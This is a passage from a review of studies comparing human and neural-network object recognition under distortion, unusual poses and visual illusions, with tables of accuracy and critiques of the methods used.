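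Part of this contrast may come from the formula. The highest score a network can reach rises as its accuracy approaches that of people, then falls as it pulls ahead of them. Klein and colleagues add that people differ less in accuracy from one another than from networks, and that alone should make their scores with one another higher.

CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, came closest to people on error consistency. The reason is unclear. Noisy Student learned from nearly as many images, but its errors were much less like people's. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, Geirhos and colleagues had it relabel the ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. That network was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very poorly on distorted images, so the benefit seems to depend on the combination of training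 method and network design.

Most of the networks had similar patterns of errors. On sketches, networks with very different designs and training methods missed largely the same images, while people missed others. Exceptions included CLIP and a convolutional network trained on 940 million images. Some of these models, which were trained on large datasets, had error patterns closer to people's than to those of standard networks.

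Such agreement need not conflict with the results on model metamers, where each network responded to meaningless images that hardly any other network recognised. Metamers reveal what a network ignores, whereas sketches remove clues that many networks may have learned to use. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar photographs exploit the same shortcuts. They found that two networks of different design trained on the same photographs agreed more than two of identical design trained on very different ones. The shared errors may therefore have more to do with ImageNet than with neural networks as such.

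### How precise the scores are

None of the early work on error consistency estimated how much a score might change with a different sample of images. Klein and colleagues estimated this by resampling. A program draws 400 images at random from a test of 400, putting each back before drawing the next, so some images occur more than once and others not at all. It computes the score, repeats this many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

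In simulations with 400 images, this range was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference that Geirhos and colleagues had found between people and networks. Each of their conditions, such as a particular level of noise, had between 160 and 640 images, but averaging over many conditions makes the final scores steadier. When Klein and colleagues resampled the whole calculation, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than networks were with people.

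The ranking of networks was much less certain, since each network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data for part of its score. A vision transformer trained in the same way as CLIP came first on that part, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies of around 75 per cent. If an observer gets almost everything right, or almost everything wrong, a handful of images determines the score.

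### Test images found in the training data

For several years the standard test of robustness was ImageNet-C, introduced in 2019. It consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as pixelation. A network trained only on ImageNet had seen few such distortions, so its accuracy on the test measured how well it handled unfamiliar ones.

Networks such as CLIP learn from enormous, lightly filtered collections of web images, many of them blurred, grainy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found examples, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a network can handle unfamiliar damage. The 2018 experiments with noise had shown that a network can beat people on a distortion it was trained on and still fail on a similar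 one.

The same doubt applies to the good results from 2021. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP's training data probably included few of their stranger distortions but plenty of grey and low-contrast pictures.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic divides the photograph into a grid and replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
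- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short coloured strokes that roughly follow its edges.
- Glitch shifts blocks of the photograph sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares alternately much lighter and much darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

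Each distortion has five strengths. Applied to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, they produce 131,040 test images.

The researchers give three reasons to think that networks are less familiar with LAION-C's images than with ImageNet-C's. They could easily find ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in LAION. Networks score lower on LAION-C. And by a common measure of the distance between two collections of images, based on a CLIP network's features, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION photographs and ImageNet-C is about 40. The lower scores are weak evidence, because people find LAION-C hard too, and some of its images contain so little information that they would be difficult even if the distortion were familiar. None of this proves that similar pictures were absent from the training data, but LAION-C is clearly a better test of unfamiliar damage than ImageNet-C.

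### People against 58 models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of the images. They compared the models with 19 students, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. Each student looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Before the main test, the students practised on clean images and on images with other distortions.

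The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best network" is the highest score among the 16 vision models for which the researchers published a full breakdown.

| Distortion | Best network | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
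| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, was the best network overall and beat even the best people by 12 points on average. ResNet-50, an older kind of ImageNet network, did far worse than the average person. People kept a small lead on mosaics and outperformed every model on vertical lines at the highest strength. The best networks were far ahead on checkerboards, shapes and stickers.

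Comparing the best network with the best person slightly favours the networks, because each distortion was tested on only about six people and many more models. But EVA-G also beat the average person on four of the six distortions, and fell behind by only 2 points on mosaics and 0.2 on glitches.

The scores for shapes and stickers need more caution. For one large vision transformer, ViT-H, Li and colleagues report averages of 64.4 per cent on shapes and 24.6 per cent on stickers. But their separate scores for the same network at each of the five distortion strengths average about 12 per cent on shapes and 45 per cent on stickers, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. The checkerboard results don't have this problem, and they show the second-largest lead over people, after shapes.

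GPT-4o did better than the average person over all six distortions, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, though only slightly, with 50.2 per cent. Both could still fail on pictures that people find easy. Gemini labelled a fish as a dog in one of the mildest mosaics, and its explanation mentioned the dog's fur. When GPT-4o made mistakes on images with stickers, it typically named something on the stickers instead of the scene behind them. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

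### Super-human accuracy and "super-human strategies"

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models are accurate because of "super-human strategies", meaning that they use many different cues, probably including background pixels, and so do not depend on any single cue that a distortion might destroy. One reason is that the networks succeeded when hardly any of the object was visible. Shapes covered 62 to 93 per cent of the object, depending on their strength, and stickers 66 to 92 per cent. The other reason is that error consistency between people and networks ranged only from 0 to 0.4.

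Those low scores are hard to interpret because each image had only one human viewer, so nobody knows how consistent two people would have been on the same images. If two people also reached only about 0.4, the best networks would be as close to a person as another person is. Klein and colleagues also list LAION-C among the studies that reported no confidence intervals.

The networks' higher accuracy also limits the scores. On checkerboards, EVA-G was right 97.2 per cent of the time and the average person 53.1 per cent. At those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.06, even if people missed every image that EVA-G missed. Combining all six distortions raises the limit to about 0.60 but can also inflate the score. People and networks both do better on mild distortions than on strong ones, and this alone makes their errors overlap.

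The experiments also left out several tests that bear on the conclusion:

- Nobody tested which cues the networks used. Replacing the background behind a covered object would have shown whether accuracy depended on it. People can use backgrounds too, for example by guessing "boat" or "fish" when they see water, so relying on the background would not by itself be a super-human strategy.
- Nobody varied the viewing time. The students saw each image for more than twelve times as long as people had in the 2018 and 2021 experiments, which makes the networks' lead more impressive. It remains unknown how much better people would do with half a minute.
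- People and networks always chose among 16 broad categories. A patch of feathers is enough to choose "bird" from that list, so a correct answer does not prove that the observer recognised the object. A longer list, or a free choice of words, might change the gap in either direction.
- The researchers set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or one vision transformer, ViT-B, would be reduced to guessing. Average accuracy depends on which of them set the limit, because a scale that ends where people fail can still leave room for networks to succeed.

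The choice of images also mattered for cropped photographs. On crops selected using people, recognition suddenly dropped by 71 percentage points for people and 14 for algorithms. But Funke and colleagues note that the network had the larger drop when a network had selected the crops.

The published scores also give some reason to doubt that robust networks in general combine many strategies. The larger BEiT v2 network, which learned partly by predicting hidden pieces of images, scored 47.7 per cent overall, about the same as the average person. It scored 43.8 per cent on stickers but only 11.8 on geometric shapes, where the average person scored 34.3. If those figures are correct, a network can handle one kind of covering and do very poorly with another. Li and colleagues suggest that EVA-G may have succeeded with covered objects because its training also included images with hidden pieces.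 If so, covered objects would be more familiar to the network than they seem.

LAION-C is therefore strong evidence that some networks can recognize images with unfamiliar distortions, but it shows much less about how those networks see.

### Training on the new distortions

Low scores on LAION-C might simply mean that the distortions had destroyed everything useful in the image. To find out, Li and colleagues took ViT-H and trained it further on over 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. The test photographs were not among them. Accuracy in per cent rose on every distortion:

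| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The images evidently contain much more information than people or ordinary networks extract. This is clearest for strong mosaics. At the second-highest strength, which replaces the photograph with a grid of 16 by 16 tiles, ViT-H's accuracy rose from 14.3 to 69.6 per cent.

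The network learned six distortions, much as the networks of 2018 learned one kind of noise, and the researchers tested it only on those six. The result therefore doesn't show that it became more robust in general. The students had no training on mosaics, and some of them might also have improved a great deal after seeing thousands with the correct answers. So the result also doesn't show that ViT-H is better at mosaics than a person could be.

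Li and colleagues suspect that the extra training taught the network clues that people would not use, but they did not look for such clues. They also treat the new scores as an upper limit for ordinary networks. Another vision transformer has already exceeded that limit on checkerboards, scoring 98.6 per cent without training on them.

### Measuring difficulty by how people do

Blur and noise have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a network copes better with one than the other. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measure every distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. They tested 31 models and used the human answers from the 2021 experiments for 14 of the 17 sets of images.

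They first convert each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), called its logit, which spreads out values close to 100 per cent. The difficulty of a distortion is then

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d is people's mean logit on the distorted images, l_u is their mean logit on undistorted ones, and s_u is how much people's logits vary on the undistorted images. People's mean logit on undistorted images was about 2.14, equivalent to 89 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 70 per cent has a logit of 0.85 and a difficulty of about −4.6.

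The scores divided the images into four groups, from those almost as easy as the originals to those on which people were guessing. People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 distorted conditions. Xu and colleagues excluded the hardest group when they compared models, because errors made by guessing can't be meaningfully compared.

For the middle two groups, moderate and severe distortion, they used error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement measures how often, beyond chance, two observers gave the same wrong label to images they both got wrong. They averaged the two measures for each model and divided by the same average for pairs of people. If a model averaged 0.2 with people, and people averaged 0.5 with one another, the ratio would be 0.4.

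Models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently close to people. The order of the other models depended on how severe the distortion was. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks' errors were more like people's than vision transformers' errors were. Under severe distortion, vision transformers were about as close to people as the models trained with text, and convolutional networks fell behind. With strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

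A single ranking over all distortions would have hidden this reversal, whose cause is unclear. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other networks on the easier images, which can lower their error consistency even if they see no differently. The models trained with text had also learned from far more pictures than most of the others. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of a network's design and its training. Their group of vision transformers also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

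After accounting for accuracy, two people were much more likely to misclassify the same distorted photographs than a person and any model were. This supports the view that networks and people use partly different features, and the comparison has the human baseline that LAION-C lacks. But when a person and a network both misclassified a moderately distorted photograph, several networks gave the same wrong label as the person nearly as often as a second person did, so some of the false clues in a damaged photograph mislead both people and networks.

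## Familiar objects in unusual poses and settings

Unusual poses are a good test of whether a network works only on familiar pictures. Unlike noise and blur, they need not remove information from a photograph. A photograph of a chair lying on its side can be as sharp and unobstructed as one of a chair standing up. Fallen chairs are common in everyday life but much less common in the photographs that people share online, from which most training sets come.

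### Turning buses and traffic lights

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 3D models of 30 objects in ImageNet categories, such as school buses and traffic lights. They first checked that Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, recognised the models in ordinary views. It was right 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for ImageNet photographs, so it had no general difficulty with computer-generated images.

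A program then put each object at a random position and distance from the camera, and rotated it by a random angle around each of three axes. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09 per cent of these poses. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference. A rotation of 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

The 97 per cent error rate can't be attributed to rotation alone, because distance varied too, and the correct answers came mostly from poses in which the object was close to the camera and so looked large. But rotation probably matters a great deal, since Inception-v3 was far more accurate with ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. The poses were sampled at random, so an upside-down bus counted as much as one on its wheels, and the 97 per cent figure does not estimate how often a network would fail in traffic.

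Alcorn and colleagues also trained a network on the poses that had caused errors, along with ImageNet photographs. The network still did not do well on other objects from the same categories. A network can evidently learn what one bus looks like from below without learning what buses in general look like from below, although 30 objects offer little variety to learn from.

### Household objects in the wrong room

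For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid thousands of people to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a phone app randomly selected one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, which it showed with an animated box. Someone might have to photograph a teapot on its side in a bedroom, for example. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

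Six ImageNet-trained networks, released between 2012 and 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on pictures of objects from 113 categories in unusual poses and settings than on ImageNet's own pictures of the same categories. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap remained. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly identified the objects in each scene about 95 per cent of the time.

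Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst rooms and viewpoints. Some of each difference is due to chance, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each category. With only about 40 photographs per category in each room, one room would have the highest accuracy even if rooms made no difference.

Retraining gives better evidence that the unfamiliar style of ObjectNet's photographs was not the only problem. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per category, its accuracy rose only from 29 to 39 per cent. On 11 other data sets, eight examples per category had raised networks' accuracy by about 37 points. With 64 ObjectNet photographs per category, ResNet-152 reached 50 per cent.

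### How much of the drop came from cropping and labels

ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs usually contain several. A network that correctly names an object other than the labelled one gets no credit. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) therefore drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the 113 categories the two datasets share, and tested networks on only the contents of each box.

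Accuracy on the cropped photographs was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole ones, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop. When Borji tested both whole and cropped photographs with his own code, cropping added 20 to 30 points, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 per cent. However, his scores for whole photographs were lower than the published ones. He estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores.

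Borji also found wrong labels, as well as objects that people would struggle to recognise because of dim light, a hand in the way or an odd design. He calls this part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal, and it doesn't show how much of the drop such pictures caused. People scored 95 per cent, which suggests that these pictures caused only a small part of it, although listing the objects in a scene is a different task from giving one label.

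Later models have closed most of the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a vision transformer with 1.9 billion weights, trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. It scored 88.2 per cent on the 113 shared categories, the highest of the models the paper compared, and 79.0 per cent on all 313. Models trained on far more images and text have gained nearly 60 points over the ResNet-152 of 2019, although Barbu and colleagues had expected the benefits of more data to level off and thought larger changes to network design might be needed. As with ImageNet-C, some of the gain may come from training images that resemble those in the test.

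### Two seconds or 40 milliseconds

Barbu and colleagues wondered whether people with too little time to look would do as badly as networks. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with computer models of 51 objects on a plain background. The 147 pictures showed the objects upright, in rotated poses that the network EfficientNet had recognised, and in rotated poses that it had got wrong. Observers chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly.

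Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering masking pattern followed each picture. People also did the task with no time limit, taking 2 seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven models trained on images and text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50 for guessing.

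| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
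| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Rotation did not affect people's accuracy when they had unlimited time, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 points. When people had only 40 milliseconds to look, they did about as badly as the classifiers. Among the machines, only the two Gemini models nearly matched people with unlimited time.

The selection of pictures exaggerates the classifiers' weakness, because EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures but on only 14.5 per cent of random poses in earlier work. The five classifiers averaged 80.0 per cent on the poses EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2 per cent on those it had not. Weighting these two scores by how often EfficientNet fails on random poses gives about 76 per cent. That is more than 20 points below people with no time limit, so the human advantage does not depend on the selection.

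The difference between 150 milliseconds and unlimited viewing is harder to interpret, because people in the unlimited condition could also read the two labels while they looked at the picture, and they had already seen each picture once. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't have these problems. The extra 110 milliseconds raised accuracy by nearly 19 points on rotated objects but only 8 on upright ones.

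### What the brain does with the extra time

An image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, whereas people take longer over hard ones. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment in which the time people took to recognise an everyday object grew in proportion to its rotation from upright. The paper suggests that people rely on feedback in the brain to recognise rotated objects, and that a feedforward network has no equivalent.

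Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations for the extra time:

- The visual system may need time to gather evidence, because signals are noisy and coarse and fine detail reach the cortex at different times.
- Signals may travel back and forth within the visual system. Processing is mainly feedforward for about the first 80 milliseconds, and the pattern shown after the picture disrupts the feedback that follows.
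- Other parts of the brain may direct attention or move the eyes from one part of the object to another. This probably starts after 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150.

The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of gathering more evidence, since a mask cuts both short. Rising response times don't show which explanation is right either. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that vision transformers also had more trouble telling a rotated object from its mirror image as the rotation grew more complex. Those networks use the same amount of computation on every picture, so larger turns may be harder for any system.

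If much of people's robustness comes from processing after the first glance, a single pass through a network resembles only the beginning of human vision. The right viewing time therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between a person and a network to inspect parcels should give the person as long as the job allows. A neuroscientist testing whether a network is a good model of the first feedforward sweep should follow Firestone's advice to give people a machine's limits, and show them brief, masked pictures. Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures in their tests with distorted photographs, but 150 milliseconds was not enough for people to do their best with rotated objects.

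People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds were as accurate as the classifiers, but the classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people recognised it. People had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline also fits a lampshade, while the classifiers recognised it, perhaps from the pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure, even when they see a picture so briefly, and networks more on detail.

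That conclusion rests on a few chosen examples. Almost half of the rotated pictures had already fooled a similar network, and this choice of pictures makes the classifiers look more alike than they otherwise would. There were also only 96 rotated pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend for measuring error consistency.

### Whether more computation is necessary

Gemini's scores count against the idea that robust recognition needs extra processing time, because Ollikka and colleagues told the models to answer in one or two words, which gave Gemini no chance to reason in writing first. Gemini may compare the picture with the two labels, as people do, but GPT-4o and Claude also had the labels and did much worse. Gemini may also have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, perhaps even of these objects, since the 3D models of them were available online. Google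 has published too little about Gemini's training to tell.

Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that diverse training data, along with a network's size and design, leads it to form features that stay the same when conditions change. On this view, a network could learn to recognise a chair from any side in a single pass if it had seen enough kinds of object from enough sides. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs scored only 70.1 per cent on rotated objects, so quantity alone was not enough. This may be because few of the photographs showed objects such as chairs from below.

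The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. Most tests of newer models require them to judge the rotation rather than name the object. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify how far a photograph had been turned. Both were right at every orientation for only 5 of 50 photographs. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) showed GPT-5.2 an object before and after a 15-degree turn, and the model correctly identified only one of the directions tested. A model could fail both tests and still recognise every object, just as a person can recognise an upside-down cup without estimating its angle.

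In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), the model Gemma-3 correctly described a portrait of an elderly man when it was upright, but called him a proboscis monkey when the picture was on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. This is only one portrait, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can, like people, spend longer on a difficult picture. But many of them encode the image only once, and their written reasoning relies on that encoding. If the encoding omits how the parts of a chair fit together, more reasoning may not recover that information. People can look again, and feedback can change how their visual system processes what they see. A model that could rotate or crop the picture and encode it again would be more like a person in this respect.

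Researchers could test whether reasoning helps by showing a model the same rotated objects and varying how long it reasons before answering. If extra time helps the model as it helps people, longer reasoning should help more with rotated objects than with upright ones. The test would need harder pictures or more than two labels, because Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored 97.7 per cent and had almost no room to improve.

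## Visual illusions shown to vision-language models

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the illusion reflects how people see rather than what they believe.

Two systems that work differently are less likely to share an unusual mistake than a correct answer. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, reasons that if a network could have learned many methods and still makes the mistakes people make, it may have learned a method like theirs. A network that doesn't share an illusion probably processes the picture differently from people, though it may just be bad at comparing lengths. A network might also report an illusion when one line really is much longer, which suggests that it has recognised a famous figure and recalled what people say about it.

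### Illusions in simple networks

Some very small networks share human illusions. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained convolutional networks to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones or correct for the colour of the lighting. These networks output an image instead of a label, so the researchers could check directly whether two identical grey patches differed in the output. In White's illusion, for example, identical grey bars look lighter or darker depending on the stripes around them.

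The noise-removing network shifted the greys in the same direction as human vision in four of five brightness illusions. The sharpening network also matched people on four, and the lighting network on three, but both reversed an illusion that the noise-removing network reproduced. Changes to the design or to the size of the pattern could remove an effect.

In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) concluded that such illusions arise in any system that has to do basic visual tasks in natural surroundings. That is evidence that networks and people converge, but only in the early processing of brightness and colour. They also warned that a network can be subject to an illusion and still respond quite differently from people.

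### Models that answer in words

Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, describe the three usual parts of a vision-language model. A visual encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns the picture into features. A connector converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Unlike a fixed-label classifier, the language model has also learned from text, including explanations of famous illusions, which gives it another way to arrive at a human-like answer. If it answers that two lines are equal, it may have compared them or it may be repeating an explanation.

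Ullman tried to separate these possibilities with ten "illusion-illusions", pictures that resemble famous illusions but are exactly what they seem. One showed Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths, and another showed an ordinary duck instead of the duck-rabbit drawing. Of eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were the best at recognising the real illusions, but they also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they reported all or nearly all of them as illusions.

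Ullman tested no people and scored the models' free answers himself. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, gave 52 people and four models the same multiple-choice questions, asking separately how each figure looked and what it was actually like. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 for 17. When the researchers altered those figures so that the apparent difference was real, GPT-4o answered both correctly for only 3 of its 21, and Claude for none of its 17. People's most common answers were right for all the altered figures they saw.

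### Altering the classic illusions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test called VI-Probe in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, using 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation. One is the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. In the altered version, the two central circles actually differ in size, by one of ten amounts. Each picture has a control without the surrounding circles, to test whether a model can compare the central circles when there is no famous figure to recognise.

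The researchers asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different. A model had to answer both correctly to score. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control for classic | Control for altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87 | 9 | 93 | 30 |
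| GPT-5 Nano | 46 | 47 | 56 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 26 | 89 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52 | 42 | 82 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71 | 23 | 89 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78 | 16 | 89 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 33 | 94 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65 | 18 | 92 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61 | 24 | 88 | 19 |
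| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 18 | 84 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 |

GPT-5 was almost always right about the classic illusions and almost always wrong about the altered ones. Sun and colleagues compare this fall with the fall on the controls:

R = (fall in accuracy on illusions) / (fall in accuracy on controls)

For GPT-5, R is 87/44, or about 2. A value well above 1 is interpreted to mean that memory overrides vision, a value near 1 that the two compete, and a lower value that vision is weak.

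Weak vision could explain more of the pattern than this scheme suggests. A model that could not compare sizes and always answered "the same" would score 100 per cent on the classic pictures and zero on the altered ones, with or without the surrounding circles. Its R would be 1, even though there was no conflict between its memory and its vision. Most of the Qwen models tend towards this pattern on the controls. Even GPT-5 scored only 52 per cent on the altered controls, so recall is needed only to explain the further drop to 4 per cent.

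Part of that drop might still come from clutter, since extra shapes can make a comparison harder. In reply, Sun and colleagues tested people to find the strength of alteration at which they noticed the change about 95 per cent of the time. They report that most models failed on the illusions before that point while still doing reasonably well on the controls. However, they also report that GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70 to 25 per cent as the alterations got stronger. A bigger difference should be easier to see, so the comparison with people is hard to interpret.

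Their most direct evidence for recall comes from pictures that left out the things to be compared. Shown only the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer figure and asked whether the two lines were equal, every OpenAI and Google model answered as if the lines were there. The models had to answer yes or no, so they might have compared the gaps between the arrowheads instead, which were equal. That explanation is less plausible for the Ebbinghaus figure, where GPT-5 always gave the usual answer although both central circles were missing, while the Claude and Qwen models never did.

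### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues then instructed the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible in the picture. The results for size illusions, in per cent, changed dramatically for GPT-5 and less so for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Picture | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic illusion | 98 | 14 | 78 | 59 |
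| Altered illusion | 2 | 66 | 23 | 51 |
| Control for classic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Control for altered | 60 | 65 | 51 | 56 |

They conclude that GPT-5 can see well enough once it stops relying on memory, but that it switches between sight and memory instead of balancing them. The scores don't support the claim that it sees well enough. A model that ignored the sizes and always gave the same answer would average 50 per cent across the classic and altered illusions. GPT-5 averaged 50 per cent before the instruction and 40 per cent after it, so it became no better at telling equal shapes from unequal ones. The main change was in its usual answer, which went from "the same" to "different".

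The change occurred only in pictures containing the illusion, since GPT-5 still labelled every pair of equal shapes in the controls correctly. Its answers might reflect learned information that such figures look unequal, or the surrounding shapes might have affected its comparison as they affect a person's. Someone judging the classic figures by eye would also call them unequal, so an instruction to rely on "direct visual perception" leaves unclear whether the correct answer is how the shapes' sizes look or what they actually are.

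### Asking how it is and how it looks

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on his own new drawings of 25 illusions and on controls without the elements that cause the illusion. He varied the instructions in eight steps, from a false hint, through a neutral question and a warning about appearances, to the illusion's name and finally the true answer. He collected 460,800 answers in all, from each model with and without "thinking", which lets it reason before it answers.

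When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or a similar factual question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. When he asked which looked longer, the illusory answers returned. Even after he had stated the truth, illusory answers made up 71 to 89 per cent of the total, depending on the model and its settings. People also still see an illusion after they learn the truth.

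But a question about which line looks longer invites the model to pick one, and it might always pick the top. Watanabe therefore also drew each figure with its arrowheads or surrounding circles reversed, so that the illusion favoured the other side. He calculated

D = (answers naming the illusion's side) / (answers naming either side)

A model that always answered "top" would score 0.5. After being told the truth, Sonnet scored 0.85 with thinking, while Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, close to chance. Sonnet did not change its answers when given false hints about the illusions, but it usually repeated false hints given with a control picture.

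Sonnet must have registered which way the arrowheads pointed in each new drawing, but it could have applied a remembered rule about which arrowheads make a line look longer. Watanabe accepts that he can't tell from his data whether the models were using such learned descriptions or experiencing a human-like illusion. For several figures, recall is the better explanation. The models reported movement or shimmering in 94 to 100 per cent of answers about control versions of two motion illusions, even though these controls lack the features that cause the effect. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and usual answer before the models replied.

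Sonnet's success with the factual questions doesn't prove that it would pass VI-Probe. The lines, circles or greys to be compared were equal in all of Watanabe's illusion pictures, so a model that recognised the figure and recalled that they are equal would be right every time. He included real differences of 10 per cent only in controls, and Sonnet detected nearly all of them. He didn't test the crucial case, a real difference inside a familiar illusion. He also tested no people, and both models come from one developer.

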